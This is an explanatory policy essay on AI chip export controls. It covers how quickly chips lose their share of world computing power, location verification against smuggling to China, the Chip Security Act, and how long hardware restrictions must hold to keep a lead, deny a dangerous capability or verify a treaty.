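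OpenAI's chips seem to have changed at about the same speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the company's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 and that Blackwell chips supplied most of it by the end of the year. This evidence is partly circular, because Epoch AI inferred the mix of chips from Nvidia's sales. But a company that quadruples its computing power in a year must be running mostly new chips, even if it keeps all its old ones.

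The H100 was therefore the main chip for leading models for two to three years, from about 2023 to 2025. Jarc's annual releases haven't shortened that period much so far. Blackwell's successor, Rubin, began shipping only in 2026, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July, almost two years after the first Blackwell sales.

Leading companies keep using chips after this period ends. Colossus 1, which xAI filled largely with Hopper chips, was the world's most powerful AI data center from September 2024 until June 2025, according to Epoch AI's records. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of it and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. OpenAI mostly rents chips on long contracts, so its chips also stay in use for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

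### A shrinking share of the world's computing power

Even a chip that works perfectly becomes less important as companies install others. To compare different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's maximum number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so an A100 counts as about a third of an H100. These figures come from specifications, and real performance differs.

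Suppose the world's total computing power doubles every m months. A batch of chips that nobody adds to then has, after t months,

share = starting share × 2^(−t/m)

If the world's AI computing capacity doubles every m months, a fixed stock of chips makes up half as large a share of it after each m months, even if none of the chips fail. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* put growth since 2022 at about 3.3 times a year, which makes m seven. Growth has since slowed. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Jason Li found that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which makes m about 8.7.

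Another recent figure, from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, is for the computing power sold each quarter rather than the total in existence. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total will eventually grow at the same rate, so its doubling time should also settle at around nine months.

The table shows this effect on one whole generation of chips, the A100. It includes the A800, the version Nvidia made for China under American export rules. Nvidia's recorded sales of both ended in 2023. The totals for 2022 and 2023 are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. Those for 2024 and 2025 are based on its estimate that the total tripled in 2025 to about 20 million. The 2026 total assumes growth of 2.6 times that year.

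| End of year | World total sold since 2022, in millions of H100-equivalents | A100 and A800 share |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | 81% |
| 2023 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 2024 | 6.7 | 5% |
| 2025 | 20 | 1.6% |
| 2026 | 52 | 0.6% |

The early percentages are rough, because the data leave out A100s sold before 2022 and cover some other makers only from 2024. Epoch AI also thinks that only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were running by then, which would put the A100's share at 2 to 3 percent. None of this changes the trend. The A100 still earns about three times its running costs, but it supplies only around 1 percent or less of the world's AI computing power.

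The H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2024 also make up a shrinking share of total AI computing power. They came to 3.6 million H100-equivalents, more than half of the total at the time. Their share fell to 18 percent a year later and will be about 7 percent at the end of 2026.

A smaller batch's share also falls quickly. A batch of 100,000 H100s, smuggled or not, would have made up 1.5 percent of the world total at the end of 2024 and 0.5 percent a year later, and would make up 0.2 percent at the end of 2026. Chip failures have little effect by comparison. Losing 1 percent of the chips each year lowers the batch's share by 1 percent, while growth in the world total of 2.6 times a year lowers it by 62 percent.

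An old batch's share of total capacity may be falling even faster for some uses. Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, because newer chips are better suited to that work than their 8-bit speed suggests. At that rate, an old batch's share halves every five and a half months.

The same arithmetic applies to how quickly a new restriction could spread. If the world's AI computing power grew 2.6 times a year and every AI chip sold from a certain date had the restriction, chips without it would supply 38 percent of that power after one year and 15 percent after two. A restriction that only Nvidia adopted would cover much less, since its chips make up just over 60 percent of the total.

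These curves are not reliable very far into the future. If the world total kept growing 2.6 times a year for four years after 2026, it would reach the equivalent of 2.4 billion H100s. Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion in 2026 but sees no guarantee that spending will keep growing so quickly. If the doubling time lengthened to two years, a batch would still have an eighth of its original share after six years, instead of less than 1 percent.

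Even as their share shrinks, the 100,000 H100s can do as many calculations in 2030 as they could in 2024, and the computing needed for a given AI ability has been falling.

### The four lifetimes of the H100

| Lifetime | What ends it | Estimate for an H100 bought in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | The owner has written off the full cost | Usually five to six years |
| Physical | The chip fails | Probably at least eight years, with around 1% of chips replaced each year |
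| Economic | Rent no longer covers running costs | About nine years if rents keep falling at the average rate since 2023 |
| Frontier | Leading companies train their best models on newer chips | Two to three years |

A chip's economic life most closely resembles a commercial window, because it tracks income over time. In Zeoli's six-year example, a commercial window defined as the time needed to earn 90 percent of the income lasts a little over five years. Accounting life is the owner's forecast of roughly the same period.

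That window applies to the chip's owner. Nvidia made its money from the H100 and H200 during the roughly three years it sold them, and it would not lose any of that money if a buyer later defeated a restriction. So the H100's earnings, unlike a console's sales curve, don't show how long a restriction needs to last. An H100 that has earned back its price several times can still do everything the restriction was meant to control.

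## Location checks on exported AI chips

Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. A smuggled H100 works as well in Shenzhen as in Texas, because nothing in the chip enforces the restriction, and American officials have no reliable way to know where a chip goes after its first export. Location verification would require a chip, or the company running it, to show roughly where the chip is. Of the restrictions proposed for AI chips, this one is the closest to becoming law, so it is the best current case for asking how long such a restriction has to last.

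### Half a million chips, perhaps

Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips may have been smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The piece is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who studied location verification with two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Indictments and press reports have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum for the number of smuggled chips. Estimating the total requires an assumption about how much smuggling has gone undetected. If half has, the total is twice the known amount, and if 90 percent has, it is ten times the known amount.

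If each smuggled chip counts as one H100, 450,000 of them would make up about 2 percent of the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a deal in which more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months. At that price, about $37,500 a chip, 450,000 chips would be worth about $17 billion.

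Chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and smugglers can divert them at each step. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces several routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export rules, has very limited resources to track these routes, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

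Feldgoise calls stopping all smuggling impossible and describes the aim of enforcement as detecting and disrupting large smuggling rings. The designers of BD+ thought about piracy in a similar way, as something to keep down rather than eliminate. By that standard, a location check can do its job even if some smugglers beat it.

### Inspections, statements and timed signals

The simplest check is to visit the data center. An inspector can pick serial numbers from the sales records and ask to see those chips. If a tenth of the chips are missing and the inspector asks for 20 at random, the chance that at least one of the 20 is missing is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. A small sample is therefore enough to catch large-scale smuggling, provided the operator has no time to prepare. However, an inspection shows only where the chips are on that day.

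The operator can also attest, or formally state, where its chips are. This costs little, and if the operator lies, prosecutors can use the false statement against it. But the statement alone doesn't show where a dishonest operator's chips are.

The third method uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than 300 kilometers per millisecond, a reply that arrives after t milliseconds must have come from within

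distance = 150 × t kilometers

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometers of the server and can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. An attacker can add delay but can't remove it, so this method is harder to fool than GPS, as IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* argues.

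CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, though it could leave doubt about a data center near a border. IAPS considers the method precise enough for export control.

The timed signal locates the secret key rather than the chip itself. If someone copied the key out of a chip, another machine in an approved country could respond in the chip's place. The check therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key, just as AACS depended on how well disc players protected theirs.

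CSET judged five kinds of check by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. Inspections by mail or video, inventory software and other kinds of geolocation were not secure enough. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. This result depends on the range of assumptions in the scenarios, particularly about how many smugglers would manage to fake a reply, and nobody has experience of that yet. Feldgoise himself says the signals have serious limitations and recommends inspections as a supplement.

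None of these methods shows who is using a chip. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Tech Policy Press) objects that a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or a training cluster with ties to China. This is a good argument against relying on location alone, but other rules now address remote use. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access to restricted chips (Dille 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). Nvidia had reportedly already told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). The remote-access rule may make location checks more important, since a Chinese company that can't rent chips abroad has more reason to smuggle them.

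### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

China reacted before the bill had advanced. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a slower chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. Edlin worried in 1984 that copy protection would drive away honest customers, and the H20 episode suggests that location checks could do the same. The size of the effect is hard to judge from this episode, because the Chinese government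 also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips. Any one of the listed options, which include inspections, company attestations and timed signals, would be enough. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be unannounced. This matters because the sampling calculation above assumes that the operator can't prepare.

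The quoted passage sets a deadline for the mechanism to start working but no minimum time for it to keep working. It also requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. The bill is as vague here as the DVD licence, which required "reasonable security" with no end date.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking, although they never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes his interview with *MIT Technology Review* and notes that Nvidia did not respond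 to requests for comment.

Nvidia's conduct soon supported Foster. On 30 November, it announced that it would require non-American neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, but it gave no date for the requirement to take effect. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It uses server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs.

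After that announcement, it is hard to argue that location checks are infeasible for cooperative customers, but they are still untested against smugglers. The requirement covers less than a quarter as many GPUs as smugglers may have taken to China in two years, and it applies to only one kind of customer. It would not cover a university that buys chips for someone else, or a reseller that never runs them.

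When the announcement came, Congress was about to question Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about export controls, and investigators were examining reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links the affair to renewed interest in legislation.

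The bill's most likely route into law is the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, lawmakers moved to add three China-focused measures to it, and Beijing protested (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By October, the House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed and that the final text could appear within days.

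The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If it took effect at the same time as the location-check requirement and Commerce used its full year, the checks would be in place for only the last six months of that minimum. The two periods don't seem to have been coordinated, though the checks would still have a purpose afterwards because the older export controls would probably continue.

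### When smuggling stops paying

The stated purpose of a location check is to keep chips out of China, so the governance window for each chip runs from its sale until smuggling it there would no longer be profitable.

Suppose that a chip costs V when new and loses a constant fraction of its value each year. Buyers in China pay a premium p above the price elsewhere, as a proportion of the chip's current value. Diverting the chip costs the smuggler c, which includes shipping, bribes, the risk of punishment and the cost of defeating the location check. Smuggling pays until the premium has shrunk to c, which happens after

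T = ln(pV / c) / δ

years, where δ is the rate at which the chip loses value. The table assumes a $40,000 chip and a premium of 25 percent, or $10,000 at first. The premium and the smuggler's costs are invented. The two rates of decline are those of the A100's rent (about 18 percent a year) and the V100's resale price over eight years (about 31 percent a year).

| Smuggler's cost per chip | Smuggling pays for, if value falls 18% a year | If value falls 31% a year |
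|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 11.6 years | 6.2 years |
| $2,000 | 8.1 years | 4.3 years |
| $5,000 | 3.5 years | 1.9 years |
| $10,000 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

A check that costs more to defeat doesn't have to hold as long. If it raises the smuggler's cost from $2,000 to $5,000, the time it has to hold falls by more than half. Microsoft reasoned similarly when it aimed to make an attack on the Xbox One cost more than ten games. For AI chips, the equivalent target is to make defeating the check cost more than the premium that a smuggled chip commands.

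The window may not close when expected, and it may reopen. If the US government allowed unlimited sales of a chip to China, the premium would disappear immediately, much as the Merge ended the demand for mining cards. It already allows some sales of the H200 case by case. But a shortage can raise the value of old chips, as it did when H100 rental prices rose by 38 percent in five months, and that could make a chip worth smuggling again. The calculation also covers only the smuggler's profit, not whether a cheap old chip can still do something that the export rules are meant to prevent.

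As with a console, the check has to protect the last unit sold as well as the first. Nvidia sold the H100 and H200 for about three years. If smuggling a chip is profitable for 4.3 to 8.1 years after its sale, a check built into a chip sold for that long has to hold for about seven to eleven years from the first sale.

Location verification has an advantage over a game console's lock, however. Disconnecting a chip does not defeat the check, because the chip stops responding and BIS has something to investigate. The benefit depends on how soon someone notices. Weekly signals would show within a week or so that a thousand chips had gone silent, while yearly inspections might take a year, by which time a chip like Zeoli's H100 would have earned about a third of its six-year income. Some chips will go silent for innocent reasons, such as repairs, but such reasons are less likely when a whole delivery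 disappears.

### Years before there is anything to break

A console maker builds the lock into the first console it sells, so every owner has it. Nvidia added its mining limiter after RTX 3080 sales had begun, and the cards already sold kept their full speed. With AI chips, the delay between the first sales and the restriction could be much longer, which would leave far more unrestricted hardware in use.

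Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 proposed ways to monitor or restrict AI computing and rated how close each was to use, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Physical inspection got the highest rating. Timed location checks in software were "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research. Highly tamper-resistant location checks built into the hardware still need research and development, as do off-switches and chips that stop working when a licence expires. Ansari based the ratings on published proposals and took the more cautious view when sources disagreed. Nvidia's announcement seven months later fits the "near-term" rating well.

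A software location check could arrive quickly. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists several methods that governments could introduce in about a year, which is the time the bill allows. The H100 already has security features that could support a location check, so some existing chips could get one through an update. Ansari cites an estimate that the system, with several dozen servers around the world, would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. One million dollars buys about 25 H100s.

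Estimates for new hardware are much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which counts a chip's calculations, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to spread. Foster plans to propose licences that would be checked before an advanced GPU could connect. If those checks need new hardware, they could face a similar delay.

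Every year spent developing the restriction adds to the number of chips without it, although growth in the world's AI computing power would soon shrink their share of the total. Even if that total doubled only every two years, it would rise from the equivalent of 52 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 87 million after 18 months and 208 million after four years, all of it on chips without the new restriction.

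The delay also makes the lock harder to design. If work on a hardware restriction begins in January 2027, the first chips would ship between mid-2028 and early 2031. If they stay on sale for three years and are worth smuggling for another 4.3 to 8.1 years, the restriction has to hold until between late 2035 and early 2042. Its designers would have to anticipate attacks nine to fifteen years ahead. The security processor in the original Xbox One, the longest-lasting of the console locks, went unbroken for a little over twelve years after the console went on sale, and for much of that time few people had a strong reason to attack it.

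Ansari adds that governments may have limited time to begin. They can impose restrictions on chips because only three companies can make the most advanced ones, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, but also Samsung and Intel. China is investing heavily in its own production. If it succeeds, its companies could buy unrestricted chips at home, although they would also have less reason to smuggle American ones.

### From hobbyists to states

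The people who broke the protections on consoles and games were mostly hobbyists, small companies and pirates with modest budgets. For several years, two people produced nearly all the full cracks of Denuvo. AI chips would attract fewer hobbyists, because hardly anyone keeps a $40,000 accelerator at home, but the people with a motive to break the location checks would have much more money.

Ansari divides these attackers into three tiers. Commercial companies that want to avoid costs or reporting would mostly look for weaknesses in software, which signed firmware and similar defences can largely address. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack the hardware physically, using equipment that anyone can buy. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits. Ansari thinks even a state could not do this economically to thousands of chips one by one, and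 sees more danger in a weakness planted during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip.

That reasoning is sound for attacks that have to be repeated in full on every chip, but less sound for attacks that are expensive only to develop. A smuggling ring that spent $20 million developing a reliable method would pay $2,500 per chip if it used the method on 8,000 chips, but only about $44 per chip if it used it on 450,000. The owner of a single Xbox could not spread the cost this way, though companies selling modification chips could. Researchers have already published attacks on the security features of current accelerators. According to a RAND report that Ansari also cites, the H100's existing protections were designed for cloud customers sharing a machine and do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack.

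Smugglers also have good reason to keep quiet, because a ring that learned to fake a chip's location would lose its investment by announcing it. The time it took to break earlier products is known only because console hackers gave conference talks, cracking groups competed to publish first, and even SlySoft, which hid its keys, advertised what its program could do. Officials might keep receiving reassuring replies for years after a location check had failed, so the absence of a public break would be weak evidence that the check was working. Surprise inspections of chips that appear to be in the right place are the obvious way to find out whether it is.

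No chip can resist every attacker, so Ansari argues for hardware that makes tampering cost more than compliance for the first two tiers of attacker and leaves evidence if a state tampers with it. The approach is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. A government that attacked its own chips would risk discovery even if the attack worked.

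This is a more realistic standard than an unbreakable lock, and it suits a treaty under which each side lets inspectors in. It helps less with smuggling. Marks of tampering on a chip in Shenzhen don't help an American inspector who can't get into the building. The evidence available to BIS would be the chip's absence from the approved data center, which someone would have to visit to discover.

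## Whether the window for AI chips ever closes

The window of roughly four to eight years for each exported chip covered only the smuggler's profit. How long a restriction has to hold depends on its purpose, and governments have three main ones:

- Keeping a lead over a rival country. The restriction matters until the chips are too slow to help the rival catch up.
- Denying a particular dangerous capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, to certain groups. The restriction matters until the capability would no longer do much harm in their hands, for example because defences exist.
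- Verifying an international agreement. The restriction matters for as long as the agreement runs, which could be decades.

### Keeping a lead

Obsolescence helps a government that wants to keep a lead. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A cluster that can train one of the largest models today could therefore do only a fifth of next year's largest training run in the same time, and less than 1 percent of the largest run three years from now. If a stock of chips stops helping a rival once it can do only a fraction x of the largest run, the window lasts

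T = ln(1/x) / ln 5

years. That is 1.4 years if x is 10 percent and 2.9 years if x is 1 percent, which is close to the H100's two to three years as the main chip for leading models. Unlike the smuggling window, this one doesn't restart with each sale, because an H100 sold in 2025 is no faster than one sold in 2022. A rival that relied on smuggling would need five times as much computing power every year to keep up.

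This argument works only if leading models depend mainly on computing power. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 language models released between late 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effect of more computing from the effects of better methods, and found that computing explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models. Between the best model of their first period and the best of their last, training computing rose almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field made computing only 7.5 times as effective. They used outside estimates of training computing for some large commercial models, but the results were similar without those models. They also left out reasoning models, which do extra computing before they answer, so the 80 to 90 percent figure may be lower for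 today's best models.

The window would be longer if growth slowed. Fivefold yearly growth until 2030 would make the largest training runs about 3,000 times larger than today's, which may be unaffordable. If the largest run only doubled each year, a stock of chips would take 6.6 years to fall from matching it to 1 percent of it. A rival may also want chips to run models it already has, and old chips stay useful much longer for that purpose.

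### Denying a capability

Developers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so each year they need less computing power to reach a given level of ability.

Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model whose training took 10^26 operations. Suppose also that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's maximum speed for 16-bit arithmetic, and that training lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The developer then needs

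10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

The chips needed for that capability would cost about $1.2 billion, at $40,000 each including servers and networking. If the computing needed falls threefold a year, about 1,070 of the same chips will be enough three years later, and they will cost $43 million.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of language models released up to 2023. Its lead author, Anson Ho, now thinks progress is faster. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, 29 chips would be enough after three years, at a cost of about $1.2 million.

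*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total computing power, outside monitored buildings. The last column of the table shows when 16 chips would be enough for the capability in this example.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
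|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 14,500 | 7,200 | 3,600 | 10.8 |
| Threefold | 9,600 | 3,200 | 1,070 | 6.8 |
| Tenfold | 2,900 | 290 | 29 | 3.3 |
| Fiftyfold | 580 | 12 | 1 | 1.9 |

The choice of rate matters a great deal, and the evidence for it is poor. Developers seldom publish how much computing they used, and tests of ability become too easy within a few years, so researchers have few models to compare over long periods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) lists four estimates, three of them between about 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. But these measure narrower things than Ho's guess. One covers image recognition. Another covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, while Ho's guess includes the later stages, which have produced much of the recent progress. The 3.2-fold figure comes from *The Price of Progress*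 (2025), which tracked the falling price of running open models, not the cost of training them.

Most estimates also describe typical progress, whereas someone trying to reproduce an old capability with little computing would copy the most efficient method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked only at the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing. It found that the computing needed fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on how the author combined the levels. MIRI campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, and fast progress strengthens its case for acting soon. But Mertens and colleagues, who have no such position, also found large falls. Among major developers, the computing needed for a modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning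 fell 50-fold in little more than two years, or at least sixfold a year. With smaller developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold.

Those falls may not carry over to a dangerous capability. Developers can train a small model to do well on a popular test without making it much better at anything else. They can also train it on a larger model's output, which is called distillation. An early example kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of the computing, but somebody had to train the larger model first. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the small model behind the 50-fold figure, by pruning and distilling a larger one. A group could use this shortcut only if it had access to a model with the dangerous capability or something close to it.

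Small groups may also benefit less from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared an older type of language model with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current ones. The transformer was 6 times as efficient in very small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If other improvements follow the same pattern, the number of chips needed will fall more slowly for small training runs than for large ones. But the experiments were tiny, and the paper extrapolated across five orders of magnitude to reach the size of real models.

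Threefold is probably too slow for this purpose, and tenfold is a reasonable central guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Even the threefold rate reverses the argument from obsolescence. After three years, 1,070 smuggled H100s would be almost useless for training a leading model, but they could reproduce the dangerous model from the year they were smuggled.

The restriction eventually stops being useful, but only because it fails. In the example, a single H100 could do the training after 4.5 years at the tenfold rate, or 9.4 years at the threefold rate. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that one consumer graphics card might eventually be enough, which would make limits on data-center chips pointless. A game publisher has less need for a restriction once it has made most of its sales, but a government that wanted to keep a biological weapon out of certain hands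 would still want that after its chip restriction stopped working.

The restriction could fail much sooner if somebody released or stole the dangerous model. According to Barnett, training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. The best open models occupy about a terabyte, which would just fit in the memory of 13 H100s, already fewer than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored buildings.

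### Wider access and a moving frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why falling costs can spread old capabilities without threatening the leaders' advantage. When computing becomes cheaper or algorithms improve, more people can afford a given level of performance. The paper calls this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to a standard accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Everyone, including the developers who spend the most, can also get better performance for the same money, which the paper calls the performance effect. The idea is adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which made a similar argument about training data.

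In the paper's main example, a leading developer, a smaller company and an individual each have a fixed budget, and none can yet train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the leader becomes able to train one first, then the smaller company and finally the individual. By then the leader has a much better model. So better algorithms don't necessarily help a rival catch up, even though they make old capabilities cheap.

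It also gives the leaders, and governments that work with them, some time to prepare. They could use a powerful model to find and fix software flaws before people with weaker models could exploit them. The window for denying a capability would then end with success, once the defences were ready. A chip restriction can help by making other groups wait. If it reduces the number of chips a group can get from N to n, and the computing needed falls by a factor r each year, it delays the group by

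delay = ln(N/n) / ln r

years. Cutting a group from 10,000 chips to 1,000 would delay it by 2.1 years at the threefold rate, one year at the tenfold rate and seven months at the fiftyfold rate.

A year would be very useful for fixing software, but it might help much less against a biological weapon. Pilz and colleagues point out that even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. They advise governments to prepare early to restrict capabilities that favour attackers so strongly.

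Some of the time could also pass before anyone starts working on defences. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that the useful period begins when a developer tells the government about a capability, which could be well after the developer started using it internally. The paper calls the resulting gap between capabilities and safety measures "adaptation lag".

Pilz and colleagues' example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone has the same algorithms, and that people can use only models they trained themselves. Dropping either of the first two assumptions widens the leaders' advantage, because leading developers have increased their spending much faster than others and keep many of their algorithms secret. Mertens and colleagues later found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computing as others to reach the same score. The third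 assumption fails once someone publishes or steals a model, because people who could never have afforded to train it can then run it.

The leaders' advantage also depends on better models being possible. If the leaders' best model is already as good at a task as any model can usefully be, others will catch up, and the leaders will have no better model to defend with.

### Verifying an agreement

An agreement to limit AI development would need chip restrictions for as long as it lasted. Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, intend their draft treaty to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, and they say this could take decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years for a run of 10^24 operations, so the limit on unmonitored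 chips would be quite effective at first.

But if the computing needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, the same 16 chips could match today's 10^24-operation model with six months of training a year from now, and with 18 days of training a year after that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitors would have to watch more and more computing, or watch a very wide range of it from the start. The draft treaty would let its members lower the thresholds and would restrict research into better algorithms. Barnett thinks any halt that lasts more than a few months would probably need such research limits. Chips are large and expensive, and few factories make them, but a researcher can work out a better algorithm almost anywhere, so a treaty could fail even if its chip restrictions held.

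*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that governments might attack the chip restrictions, since secretly evading them could bring an economic or military advantage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a security processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that could enforce limits on training. The processor would have to resist attacks by states to earn every country's trust, but the proposal accepts that early versions may not be that secure. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed hardware that could resist a state among its projects for future research. The main American standard for tamper-resistant security hardware was not explicitly designed with state attackers in mind.

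Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with inspectors who had continuing physical access to the chips. If that access lasted, inspectors could replace a weak mechanism, so each design would have to last only until the next replacement rather than for decades, much as the protection on a Blu-ray disc had to last only until the studio could change it on later films.

Barnett also describes a last resort for governments that no longer trust the monitoring. They could switch off or disconnect their chips and let the other side check that they had done so. The drawback is that this would also stop ordinary use of AI. A government might demand a shutdown on suspicion alone, so a restriction has to both work and convince the other side that it works.

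### What one failure costs

Piracy costs a company a fraction of its revenue. That fraction shrinks as the product ages, and a few determined pirates hardly affect it. A chip restriction meant to deny a capability could fail completely if one capable group evaded it for long enough to train a dangerous model. A late break may be as harmful as an early one, or worse, because the group would need fewer chips by then.

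Suppose that five groups have the money and skill to try, and that each has a 2 percent chance per year of succeeding unnoticed. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds within T years is

1 − 0.98^(5T)

That is a chance of 10 percent after one year and 64 percent after ten. Stopping 98 percent of would-be pirates every year would be a very good result for a console maker, but the same success rate would probably not be enough here over a decade. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has good estimates.

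A restriction meant to keep a lead in AI is closer to the commercial case, because half as many smuggled chips would do about half the damage. Even when the aim is to prevent a dangerous capability, defeating the restriction on one chip achieves nothing as long as training takes 29,000 of them. But as the number needed falls to 290 and then 29, defeating the restriction on fewer and fewer chips can be enough to defeat its whole purpose.

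How quickly someone notices a break also matters. In a table of ways governments could lose control of AI, Barnett says that defeating hardware monitoring is reversible, but that creating a dangerous model is "almost impossible" to reverse because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. The attacker in the worked example needs only 100 days to train a model, so a yearly inspection could miss the whole training run. Weekly location signals would leave time to stop it, unless the attacker could fake them.

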